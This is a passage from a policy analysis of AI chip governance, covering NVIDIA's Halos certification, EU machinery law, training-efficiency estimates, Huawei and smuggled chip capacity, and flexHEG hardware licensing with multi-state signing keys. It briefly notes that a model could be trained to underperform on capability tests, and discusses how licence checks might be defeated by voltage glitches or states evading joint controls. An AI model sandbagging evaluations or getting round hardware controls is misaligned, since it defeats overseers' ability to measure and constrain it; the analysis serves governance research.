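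The announcement makes it easy to think that all of this is certified. The details in NVIDIA (2026) and the accompanying technical documents are more modest. (TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland are German testing companies.)

| Item | Who examines it | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Thor chip and core software, for cars | TÜV SÜD | Inspected against ISO 26262 |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and sensor link, for robots | TÜV Rheinland | Inspection for "certification readiness" in progress |
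| Example system for loading trailers | TÜV Rheinland | Inspected as a safety concept |
| A customer's use of these parts | NVIDIA's own lab | Inspected product by product |
| The finished robot | An outside agency | Left to the robot maker |

NVIDIA's technical post on the launch made a stronger claim, that both companies' assessments "confirm compliance across both domains". NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page now advises readers to check the current certificates for the exact configuration and scope.

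The phrase "Halos Certified" also needs careful reading. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* defines it as a review of a product's design and documents by NVIDIA's experts, and adds that final certification by an outside agency is separate. ANAB, an American body that checks inspectors, has accredited the lab. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) presents this as independent verification of the lab's competence and impartiality. But ANAB verified the lab, not the products, and the lab belongs to NVIDIA, whose technology it inspects. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classes the lab as a "second party" body and lists NVIDIA's own manuals, which are based on international standards, among the requirements the lab applies.

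After all these inspections, the robot maker still has to do most of the work specific to its robot. It has to decide what the robot will do and who will be near it, analyse the hazards, choose sensors and brakes, write the software that controls when the robot stops, and get the finished machine certified. NVIDIA can't do this for its customers because the same computer might control a forklift or a robot that helps patients out of bed.

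The trailer-loading example shows how much depends on that work. Autonomous forklifts tend to crawl or stop inside trailers because their safety sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. NVIDIA's design uses cameras on the building and an AI model to look for people. If the loading area is empty and the forklift is inside the trailer, a simple program on the safety island mutes the forklift's own safety system so the forklift can work at full speed. When a worker enters, the program turns that system back on.

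A learned model now helps determine when to switch off a simpler safeguard, which reverses the usual arrangement. If the model misses a person, the forklift keeps moving at full speed. NVIDIA's design combines several cameras and restores the safeguard when a light fails, steam covers a camera or the images look unlike the training data.

Adding a second camera helps less when both cameras can miss a person for the same reason. Suppose each camera misses one worker in 10,000, and 50 workers enter each day. If the misses were independent, both cameras would miss the same person about once in 5,500 years. If 10% of misses had a shared cause, as the humanoid study assumes for its switches, this would happen about once in 5.5 years. Two cameras that feed the same model probably share more than 10% of their misses.

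### Machinery and vehicle law

From January 20, 2027, makers who sell new machines, including robots, in the European Union must follow the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. They must assess the risks, document how they reduced them and put a CE mark on the machine. For most machines, the maker can do the assessment itself.

A robot needs assessment by an outside body if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. A learned detector that stops the robot when a person comes near would be the clearest example. A robot that uses a learned model only to plan its movements, with a conventional controller to stop it, could avoid the requirement. The rule therefore gives robot makers a reason to adopt the Simplex arrangement. Its wording is ambiguous, because a model that learned everything before the sale doesn't obviously evolve, and makers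 could use this to skip the outside assessment.

The Regulation also covers some of what happens after the sale. Self-evolving systems must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Safety software must record data on its decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. Anyone who makes a substantial change that the original maker didn't plan for, including a software change, can take on the maker's legal duties. Export licences don't deal as well with a buyer who loads a different model after the sale. But the Regulation doesn't apply to machines already on the market, and a new chip rule would have the same problem with chips already in use.

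Cars go through separate approval systems. The EU, Japan and many other countries apply UN regulations, which require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver remains available. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over and stop the car if nobody responds within about ten seconds. Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. Both require the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car. The EU also has an approval route for fully automated vehicles, and UN negotiators have worked on a broader regulation that relies on a safety case.

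The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which contain little about driving software. The federal regulator can investigate crashes and order recalls. Some states add their own conditions, such as California, which requires a permit to operate driverless cars on public roads.

In all these systems, the condition applies to the machine that contains the computer. A carmaker can buy and store a thousand Thor computers without any safety assessment and break no vehicle law. The legal test comes when the maker puts a computer into something that can hurt people. This is a much better stage for a safety condition than the point of sale, because someone now knows which model the computer will run, how long the model may reason and what it controls.

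### The supplier at the gate

NVIDIA sells the chip, writes the manuals, runs the lab that inspects customers against those manuals, and leads the committee for IEC 61508, one of the standards the manuals are based on. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) raised the commercial concern in the trade press a week after the launch.

*机器人进工厂，先过英伟达这一关*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, compares Halos with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. NVIDIA gave CUDA away, universities taught it, and AI software came to depend on it, so developers stayed even when a rival's chip had more memory and bandwidth. Halos could add a "compliance lock", because a robot maker that changed its chip halfway through certification might have to start again, even if the new chip were better.

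NVIDIA argues that customers save time and money because they don't have to reassess the computer from scratch. TMTPost, despite its criticism, thinks that Halos could cut certification from four or five years to about two. It gives no source for those figures, but saving that much time would matter a lot to a start-up that has, by TMTPost's estimate, 36 months between raising money and mass production. Shared components can also make robots safer, since a flaw that one customer finds can be fixed for all of them. NVIDIA has published the code of its external-camera system, and outside agencies make the final decision.

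Both sides have a point, and the benefit to small robot makers seems real. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor ISO 13849 requires Halos, so a rival can take its own computer straight to TÜV Rheinland. The danger would grow if factories or insurers demanded the Halos label, or if a government required it. More openness would help, because a competitor, a regulator or an injured worker's lawyer can't easily judge a certificate without seeing the requirements behind it. The lab's requirements for robots include an application note on using IGX in safety systems, which NVIDIA provides only under a non-disclosure agreement.

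### Could data-centre chips follow?

Experience with cars offers some support for co-design. A safety island has to be designed into the chip from the start, and chip makers include it years before most of the robots that will use it exist. The method also still works when the chip changes, because the requirement concerns the vehicle's risk and engineers work out what the hardware must do.

The method fails at its first step when the product is a data-centre chip. To score a hazard, engineers need to know the situation, the possible injury and whether anyone could prevent it. The same H100 might translate a menu, design a drug or look for weaknesses in a power grid's software. Engineers cannot give those uses a single score for exposure or severity, so they cannot set an integrity level or a failure target. General-purpose humanoids are starting to raise the same problem, which is one reason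 why it is useful to limit a robot to a "defined task and movement space".

Regulators can also compare automated cars with human drivers, and change the rules if the cars do worse. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, or roughly one per 3 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Harm from a model in a data centre may happen in another country, months later, with other causes in between, and the worst kinds may never be common enough to calculate a rate.

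A chip maker could still certify a data-centre chip as a safety element out of context, but for narrower claims. It could show, for example, how rarely a random fault would make an operation counter miscount or a licence check allow unapproved work. That would make the enforcement hardware more reliable, whatever rule a government used it to enforce.

Safety certification would show little about resistance to deliberate attacks. A safety island resembles the guarantee processor in the flexHEG design, but a car's owner wants the island to work, while the owner of a licensed chip may want the guarantee processor to fail. Suppose a brief voltage glitch defeats a licence check once in a million attempts. That could be rare enough to ignore as a random fault, but an attacker who can try a thousand times a second would get through in about 17 minutes on average.

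## Would better software or chips made elsewhere defeat the link?

A licence check, however reliable, has no effect on an AI system that runs on a chip without one. Critics of the link expect this to become normal. Better methods let developers train capable models on fewer chips, anyone can download models that run on an ordinary computer, and China makes AI chips that American rules don't reach. The critics are right about harm that takes only one device, but conditions on chips could stay useful for some years against harm that takes tens of thousands of chips.

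### The same model from fewer chips

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, training an equally capable one two years from now, in the same number of days, would take:

10,000 ÷ 6² ≈ 280 chips

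The researchers first had to compare models that had taken different tests. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of ability. They then assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training computation:

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying the computation by:

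e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, the factor by which the required computation falls each year. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, a figure Ho and colleagues distrust. Their full range for k is 1 to 50, so after two years the job might still take 10,000 chips, or it might take four. They also assume that methods improve equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. An older estimate puts k at 3, well inside their range.

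| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold yearly gain | Chips needed, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 120 | 8 |

These figures concern training, but running a model of a given ability has also become cheaper. Gomes, citing a Stanford report, writes that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

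Leading developers haven't responded by buying fewer chips, and the formula shows why. Ability at the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have produced only about 0.3 of that on a fixed amount of computation. The remaining 0.25 takes:

e^(0.25 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 4.4 times as much computation each year

That is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training computation that Epoch AI has observed. A developer that never added computing power would keep improving, but at little more than half the frontier's speed. Companies that can afford to therefore pursue both better software and more computing power. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and today's largest has about 1.1 million.

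A single training run understates what the frontier needs, because developers also use their chips for the experiments that produce better methods.

A condition on chips can therefore keep applying to developers training the most capable models for as long as they need large fleets of chips. But if the condition is meant to stop people from getting a particular ability, it works only until that ability requires little computing power.

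### Models on ordinary devices

Using a model that someone else has trained and released takes fewer than 280 chips. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run many of them on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor their use.

These programs usually rely on quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 GB and fits on a good laptop. On a machine that reads 273 GB a second from memory, such as the Jetson T5000, it can generate at most 18 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses 3 billion weights per token could reach about 180. That is fast enough for most work without a tight deadline, including some harmful work.

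Larger open models need a server, but renting one is cheap. The Firefox attacks with GLM 5.3 cost about $1,000 each. Developers can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers (distillation), so some abilities that first appear in data centres later reach personal computers.

A government could try to extend chip conditions to small devices. Ansari cites a warning that lowering the limits far enough to catch miniature AI systems would disrupt much innocent academic and business use. Lowering the limits would also not affect the computers people already own.

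Gomes argues that restricting access to models can make matters worse, because demand moves to places where nobody is supervising. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence about office workers but weak evidence about whether a restriction would stop the few people who want to cause serious harm. Gomes would leave the weights open and have chips attest to how people use them, which seems a reasonable plan for new servers but has the same difficulty with old computers.

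### Training across distant sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place, because the chips have to exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each site work alone and combine its results with the others' only occasionally. Ansari reports that start-ups have used these methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites once every 38 minutes.

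The long interval makes an ordinary internet connection sufficient. With two bytes per weight, 10 billion weights come to 20 GB, and sending 20 GB every 38 minutes takes:

160 billion bits ÷ 2,280 seconds ≈ 70 million bits a second

Many home connections are faster than that. Sending the same data every second would take 160 billion bits a second.

The political scientist Milton Mueller concludes that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling practically all computing infrastructure. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and thinks that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if the methods keep improving. It is still unclear whether those methods can keep up with the frontier. A model with 10 billion weights is typically far below California's threshold.

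Spreading the chips out also doesn't reduce how many a developer needs, and slow connections can only lengthen the run. Distributed training therefore weakens rules that depend on spotting huge buildings or limiting the connections between chips. It does much less to weaken a licence that each chip must renew wherever it is. Cloud companies that rent out parts of the same run would have to compare records to recognize its full size.

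### Rented chips

Chinese companies also get computing power by renting American chips abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia, and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Many of the region's contracts with Chinese customers last five to seven years.

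The combined performance of 15,000 B200s is about 590 million TPP, roughly 50 times the limit in the November remote-access rule. Nobody has published a measured total for such rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if cloud companies track the figure, they don't share it publicly or, as far as the author knows, with the American government.

A rented chip is still an American design in a known building, so a condition built into it would still apply. But a location check alone would not help.

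### Huawei's chips

Conditions built into American chips don't apply to chips that Huawei designs and sells in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the largest sites that use Huawei's chips, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified cooling equipment on satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and worked out how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

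Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity at Horinger at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI reviewed in depth are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

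Seven per cent of the world's largest site is still a lot of computing. The largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100 equivalents. If Horinger's chips performed as well in practice as 80,000 H100s, Horinger could finish a training run at California's threshold in about 36 days.

Huawei's chips probably wouldn't perform that well, because the company's software is less mature than NVIDIA's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from engineers Huawei sent, but never completed a run and went back to NVIDIA.

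Running finished models on Ascend chips has gone much better. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) reports that the system already handles large-scale user traffic. On the Ascend 950DT, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. Each user then received about 138 tokens a second, more than twice the speed NVIDIA estimates for today's popular coding agents.

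This is a serious problem for any plan to control fast reasoning through American chips. The 950DT performs about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, but it reads 4 TB a second from memory, slightly more than the H100. At the price Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as NVIDIA's much more powerful B300. Comparisons based on arithmetic therefore understate Huawei's strength at inference.

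Huawei's main difficulty is quantity. It will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's full report puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and NVIDIA's at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. The Hudson Institute cites IFP's lower estimate that Huawei makes 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States.

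The shortage is mostly of high-bandwidth memory. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Others use slower memory, smuggled memory or stockpiled foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

Buyers in other countries can't easily escape American conditions by switching to Huawei. In September the company shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That could change by the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. NVIDIA would still be far ahead, but Huawei's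 output that year would be more than half of what NVIDIA is making now.

### Smuggled chips

China also has American chips that it obtained illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about eight times Horinger's present capacity. The smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

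Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It started with the nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents that indictments and press reports allege were smuggled, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gave 700,000. The 90% interval for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because investigators might be detecting anything from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower, but their ranges overlap with this one.

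Smuggling is a better argument for the link than against it, because a smuggled NVIDIA chip would carry any lock NVIDIA had built into it. The chips already in China have no such lock, though, and nobody can add one without the owner's help.

### How much time could controls buy?

Supporters of chip controls reply that even incomplete controls can be useful. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if China had imported three million H200s in 2026, its own chip makers would have needed until at least 2028 or 2029 to supply as much computing power. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output this year.

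The rate at which training methods improve gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a Chinese developer has a twenty-fifth of the computing power of an American one. With a sixfold yearly gain, it could train an equivalent of today's American model after:

ln 25 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.8 years

With a threefold gain, it would take 2.9 years. The real delay is probably shorter, because a developer can devote more of its chips to one run, rent chips abroad, or learn from models that others have released. But the American developer also keeps advancing, so the gap won't necessarily close by then.

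The shortage does seem to have an effect. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a lack of computing power is holding back Chinese AI companies, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much as the entire Chinese industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Two analysts separately reached nearly the same number, one by looking at supply and the other at demand, though the second admits they could both be wrong.

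The delay also gives Chinese companies a reason to make Huawei's chips work. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which developers move more work onto Ascend chips, expose their weaknesses and help Huawei fix them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. From then on, a safety condition on NVIDIA's chips would do little to constrain DeepSeek. Such controls are therefore most useful if governments and companies use the delay for something specific, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in widely used software before more people have models that can exploit them.

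### Large fleets and many agents

Better methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips, because every agent needs computing power while it works. If one H100 equivalent could serve ten agents at a useful speed, Horinger could run about 810,000 at once and Colossus 2 about 11 million. A personal computer might run one or a few.

Memory bandwidth is the better measure for this kind of work, but it hardly changes the comparison. If Colossus 2 used B200-class chips throughout, Horinger would have about 9% of its bandwidth, compared with 7% of its arithmetic throughput.

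Some dangers, such as automating a large share of AI research or attacking thousands of organisations at once, require a great many agents working in parallel. Conditions on data-centre chips could limit activity on that scale even if every laptop in the world ran a capable model. But as models become more efficient, the same chips can run more agents, so a fixed limit on chips would gradually allow more of them.

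### Revising the thresholds

Governments can also lower a training threshold as methods improve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel meet regularly to do this. Whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than its predecessors, the panel could reduce the threshold to match. The panel would use the tests only to set the threshold, so they wouldn't have to anticipate every dangerous ability. The threshold would still need a wide safety margin, because such tests are imprecise.

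Lowering the threshold could work for a few years, but not indefinitely. If the gain is sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and to 7.7 × 10^22 after four. The four-year figure is below the 10^23 that, according to Gomes, the European Commission uses as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. A threshold that low would no longer single out exceptional models, and regulators would be supervising universities and small companies. By then a developer might need only eight chips, about as many as one server holds.

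### Which risks need a fleet?

| Risk | Computing it takes | Could conditions on chips help? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model more capable than any before it | Tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months | Yes, while most advanced chips are American designs |
| Someone runs 100,000 agents at once | Thousands of chips | Yes, if the conditions cover rented chips |
| A rival reproduces an existing model | Fewer chips each year | They can delay it |
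| Someone misuses a downloaded model | One computer or server | Very little |
| A car or robot misjudges a situation | One on-board computer | Not by restricting who gets chips |

The link is most likely to hold for the first two risks. Even there, it depends on NVIDIA and other American designers keeping their lead in chip quantity, which looks likely until about 2028 and less certain after that.

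A lock on new data-centre chips comes too late to prevent misuse of a downloaded model, because people already have the model and the hardware to run it. Getting security fixes to users sooner would have done more against the Firefox attacks.

Cars and robots also need only one computer each, but a government can regulate the machine without controlling its chip. The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to a new robot sold in Europe whether its computer comes from NVIDIA or Huawei.

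## Who would decide, and would others accept it?

If governments made an AI chip's sale or operation depend on safety, an authority would have to decide which chips and buyers pass, and it would have no good test for this. For chips sold abroad, it would also be deciding which chips another country's companies, hospitals and armed forces could use.

### The missing standard

An American laboratory can confirm how powerful an H200 chip is before it is exported to China, but there is no agreed test to show whether the models the chip will run are safe.

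No existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, according to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview of the flexHEG design. This gap looks fairly easy to close. They suggest that governments require such protection in chips they buy for sensitive work, and that FedRAMP, the American security programme for cloud services, require it too. They also expected export rules to create demand, especially the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required strong security at some foreign data centres. BIS removed most of that rule in November 2026, so chip makers now have one less reason to build the protection.

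A standard for models is much harder to write. Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that would require regular tests during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. But a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on those tests, and Petrie's team calls preventing this "a very difficult open problem". Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a global "pause button" for AI training, avoid using tests as the trigger because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of.

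The chip also can't make up for the missing test by judging how its owner uses it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that a chip could easily tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

For now, a release standard could cover only what somebody can check, such as the chip's security features, the buyer's identity and whether the operator follows a published safety framework. Such a standard would be useful, but calling a chip "safe" because it had passed would be misleading.

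### Who could hold the authority?

Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules for a flexHEG chip, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a large group of states. An owner might lock its own chips to prove to customers that it can't read their data. But rules set by the owner wouldn't restrain one who wanted to do something dangerous, which leaves three serious candidates.

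| Who decides | Closest existing example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Knows the hardware and needs no new law | Profits from the sales it would have to refuse |
| National regulator | BIS export licences | Has legal powers and answers to elected politicians | Decides for people abroad who have no say |
| Group of states | Nuclear inspections | No single government controls the rules | Slow, and members can block each other |

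A chip maker could start soonest, but if it turned away a large buyer on safety grounds, it might lose the sale to a competitor. If it dominated the market, it could use safety as an excuse to turn away customers it disliked for other reasons.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a national regulator or a treaty body set each chip's computing allowance and renew its licence. Renewal could normally be automatic. They say the authority might consider compliance with safety protocols, but their examples of reasons to refuse renewal are a chip that has moved to a prohibited country, a link to a banned user and a change in export rules. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that such a licence was mainly a tool of foreign policy.

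Joint control by several states is meant to address that suspicion. Aarne and Petrie would have states jointly approve the rules that chips enforce. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest joint approval for releasing models. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and several parties might have to cooperate to unlock them. Neither group proposes an international committee to approve each chip sale.

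### Five signatures and a deadline

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each approving state or bloc has its own signing key, and every chip contains the matching public keys. New rules need a signature from every approver. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid version locks.

If renewing the existing rules also required every signature, one government could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. Suppose there are five approvers, and each independently refuses one request in ten:

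chance that all five sign = 0.9^5 ≈ 59%

| Signatures needed out of five | Chance that a renewal succeeds | Keys a thief would have to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 5 |
| 4 | 92% | 4 |
| 3 | 99% | 3 |

If renewals required unanimous approval, four quarterly renewals in a row would succeed only about 12% of the time. This estimate assumes that refusals are independent, which they wouldn't be because allies tend to act together, but the risk of deadlock is still serious. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority could extend existing rules, while new rules would still need everyone's approval.

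This means a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly work with a few others to extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but a state might claim that some had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

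Requiring unanimity also lets the government least worried about AI limit how strict the rules can be. The rules could fall behind the hardware, because a new chip could go from announcement to mass production while five governments argued about it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues find older treaties encouraging. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have uncovered undeclared activity in Iran. But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls, is voluntary, works by consensus and doesn't include China.

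The nuclear example supports inspection more than remote control. Inspectors can visit a plant and report what they find, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but neither can switch off a reactor in another country.

### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed NVIDIA to resume selling the H20 in China. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, as well as unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that NVIDIA could already track and remotely disable its chips. According to TRT World, it based the summons on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

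NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. The Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction in May, so no American law required the H20 to report its location, let alone have an off-switch. The proposal alone had given a foreign regulator grounds for suspicion. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts about American chips, since it wanted its own companies to use Huawei's.

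The following week, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered at greater length in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber pointed out that NVIDIA's chips are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also wrote that researchers had found flaws in the Clipper chip and its government backdoor that could have let attackers tamper with the software.

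The Clipper comparison is a strong argument against secret access but a weaker one against a published licensing system with no "off" command. The parking-brake comparison still applies to such a system, because a dealer who had to approve the car's use every month would have much the same power as one with a remote control.

The only kind of control Reber accepted was optional software that customers know about and manage themselves. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence fitted that description at first. NVIDIA now plans to make foreign neoclouds use it. They will still know about the software, but they won't be able to keep buying from NVIDIA if they refuse it. The company has moved some way from its 2025 position, although location software still can't stop a chip from working.

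### Could a foreign buyer trust the lock?

NVIDIA's denial, in a blog post, couldn't settle the H20 dispute because Chinese officials had no independent way to check it. Petrie and colleagues propose making the whole flexHEG design public. They also recommend encouraging NVIDIA to publish the design of the GPU System Processor, a security component already in its chips. Publishing that design would have answered the Chinese regulator better than the blog post did.

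A public design can still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries should design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other.

If the countries couldn't work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only when the two agreed. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its own processor to unlock forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think the extra overhead would be tolerable, for example if it rose from 5% to 10%. But a fault in either processor could lock the chip, so accidental shutdowns would be more likely.

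Buyers would also need to know that the chips they received matched the published design. Inspectors could take one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If a factory had altered n devices, and the tests always recognized an altered one, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^n

The chance of detection is 63% if 1,000 devices are altered, but less than 1% if only eight are, which is enough to fill one server. Sampling could therefore deter large-scale sabotage, but an intelligence agency might still get a few altered chips through.

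**Privacy** depends mostly on what the authority asks to see. A flexHEG chip could prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Aarne and Petrie add that users would always know what they were proving and could refuse. But being able to refuse means little if users would lose their licence for doing so.

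Al Ramiah and colleagues' rules for cloud companies would reveal much more. Above a set amount of computing, providers would have to verify customers' identities, record what their projects were for, keep logs and report suspicious activity. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a bank that paid $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to monitor its customers properly. A cloud company facing fines that large would probably report customers even when it had only slight doubts about them. A drug company with a secret project might reasonably prefer the chip's signed statement.

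**Shared failures** are the objection that current designs address least well. A single flaw in the licensing system, or a failed negotiation, could stop chips in many countries at once. Aarne and Petrie propose a "baseline ruleset", a limited set of permissions that would never expire. It might allow small groups of chips to run anything and let previously approved models keep working. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model while governments argued. But Aarne and Petrie expect the ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions, so the first chips might be subject to licensing without this fallback.

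Keeping the functions narrow would be a safer way to start. The flexHEG enclosure would react to tampering automatically, and nobody could trigger that reaction remotely. Aarne and Petrie would also put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, not on personal devices. CSIS reports that an early draft of the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware and "edge devices", meaning computers outside data centres, and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Exempting edge devices addresses much of NVIDIA's concern about medical scanners and cars, but it also leaves out the machines that must respond fastest.

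Tamper evidence would be simpler still. Early systems could use locks, seals and cameras to show inspectors whether someone had opened a server. A broken seal would lead to an investigation without shutting anything down. This suits a cloud company with a known address and a reputation to protect, but it does little once a smuggler has disappeared with the chips.

Some buyers will dislike even these controls and look for another supplier. For now Huawei has too few chips to serve many of them, which gives American companies a few years to build a system that foreigners might accept. If other governments helped design the controls and held some of the keys, their companies would have less reason to switch when Huawei's supply improved.

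### When would a state keep its promise?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would stick to an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Losing the AI race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Winning is worth W. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first would win a race that avoided one, then cheating doesn't pay as long as:

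W × (1 − c) × p < 1

The table shows the value of p above which cheating is worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie's example uses W = 1.5 and c = 10%, which gives a threshold of 74%.

| Value of winning (W) | No chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | One-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | Never pays |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 50% |

The result depends heavily on how much each government wants to win. At W = 2 and a 10% risk, even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. The model is also slightly too optimistic, because a country that lost the race would usually still have something left. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%.

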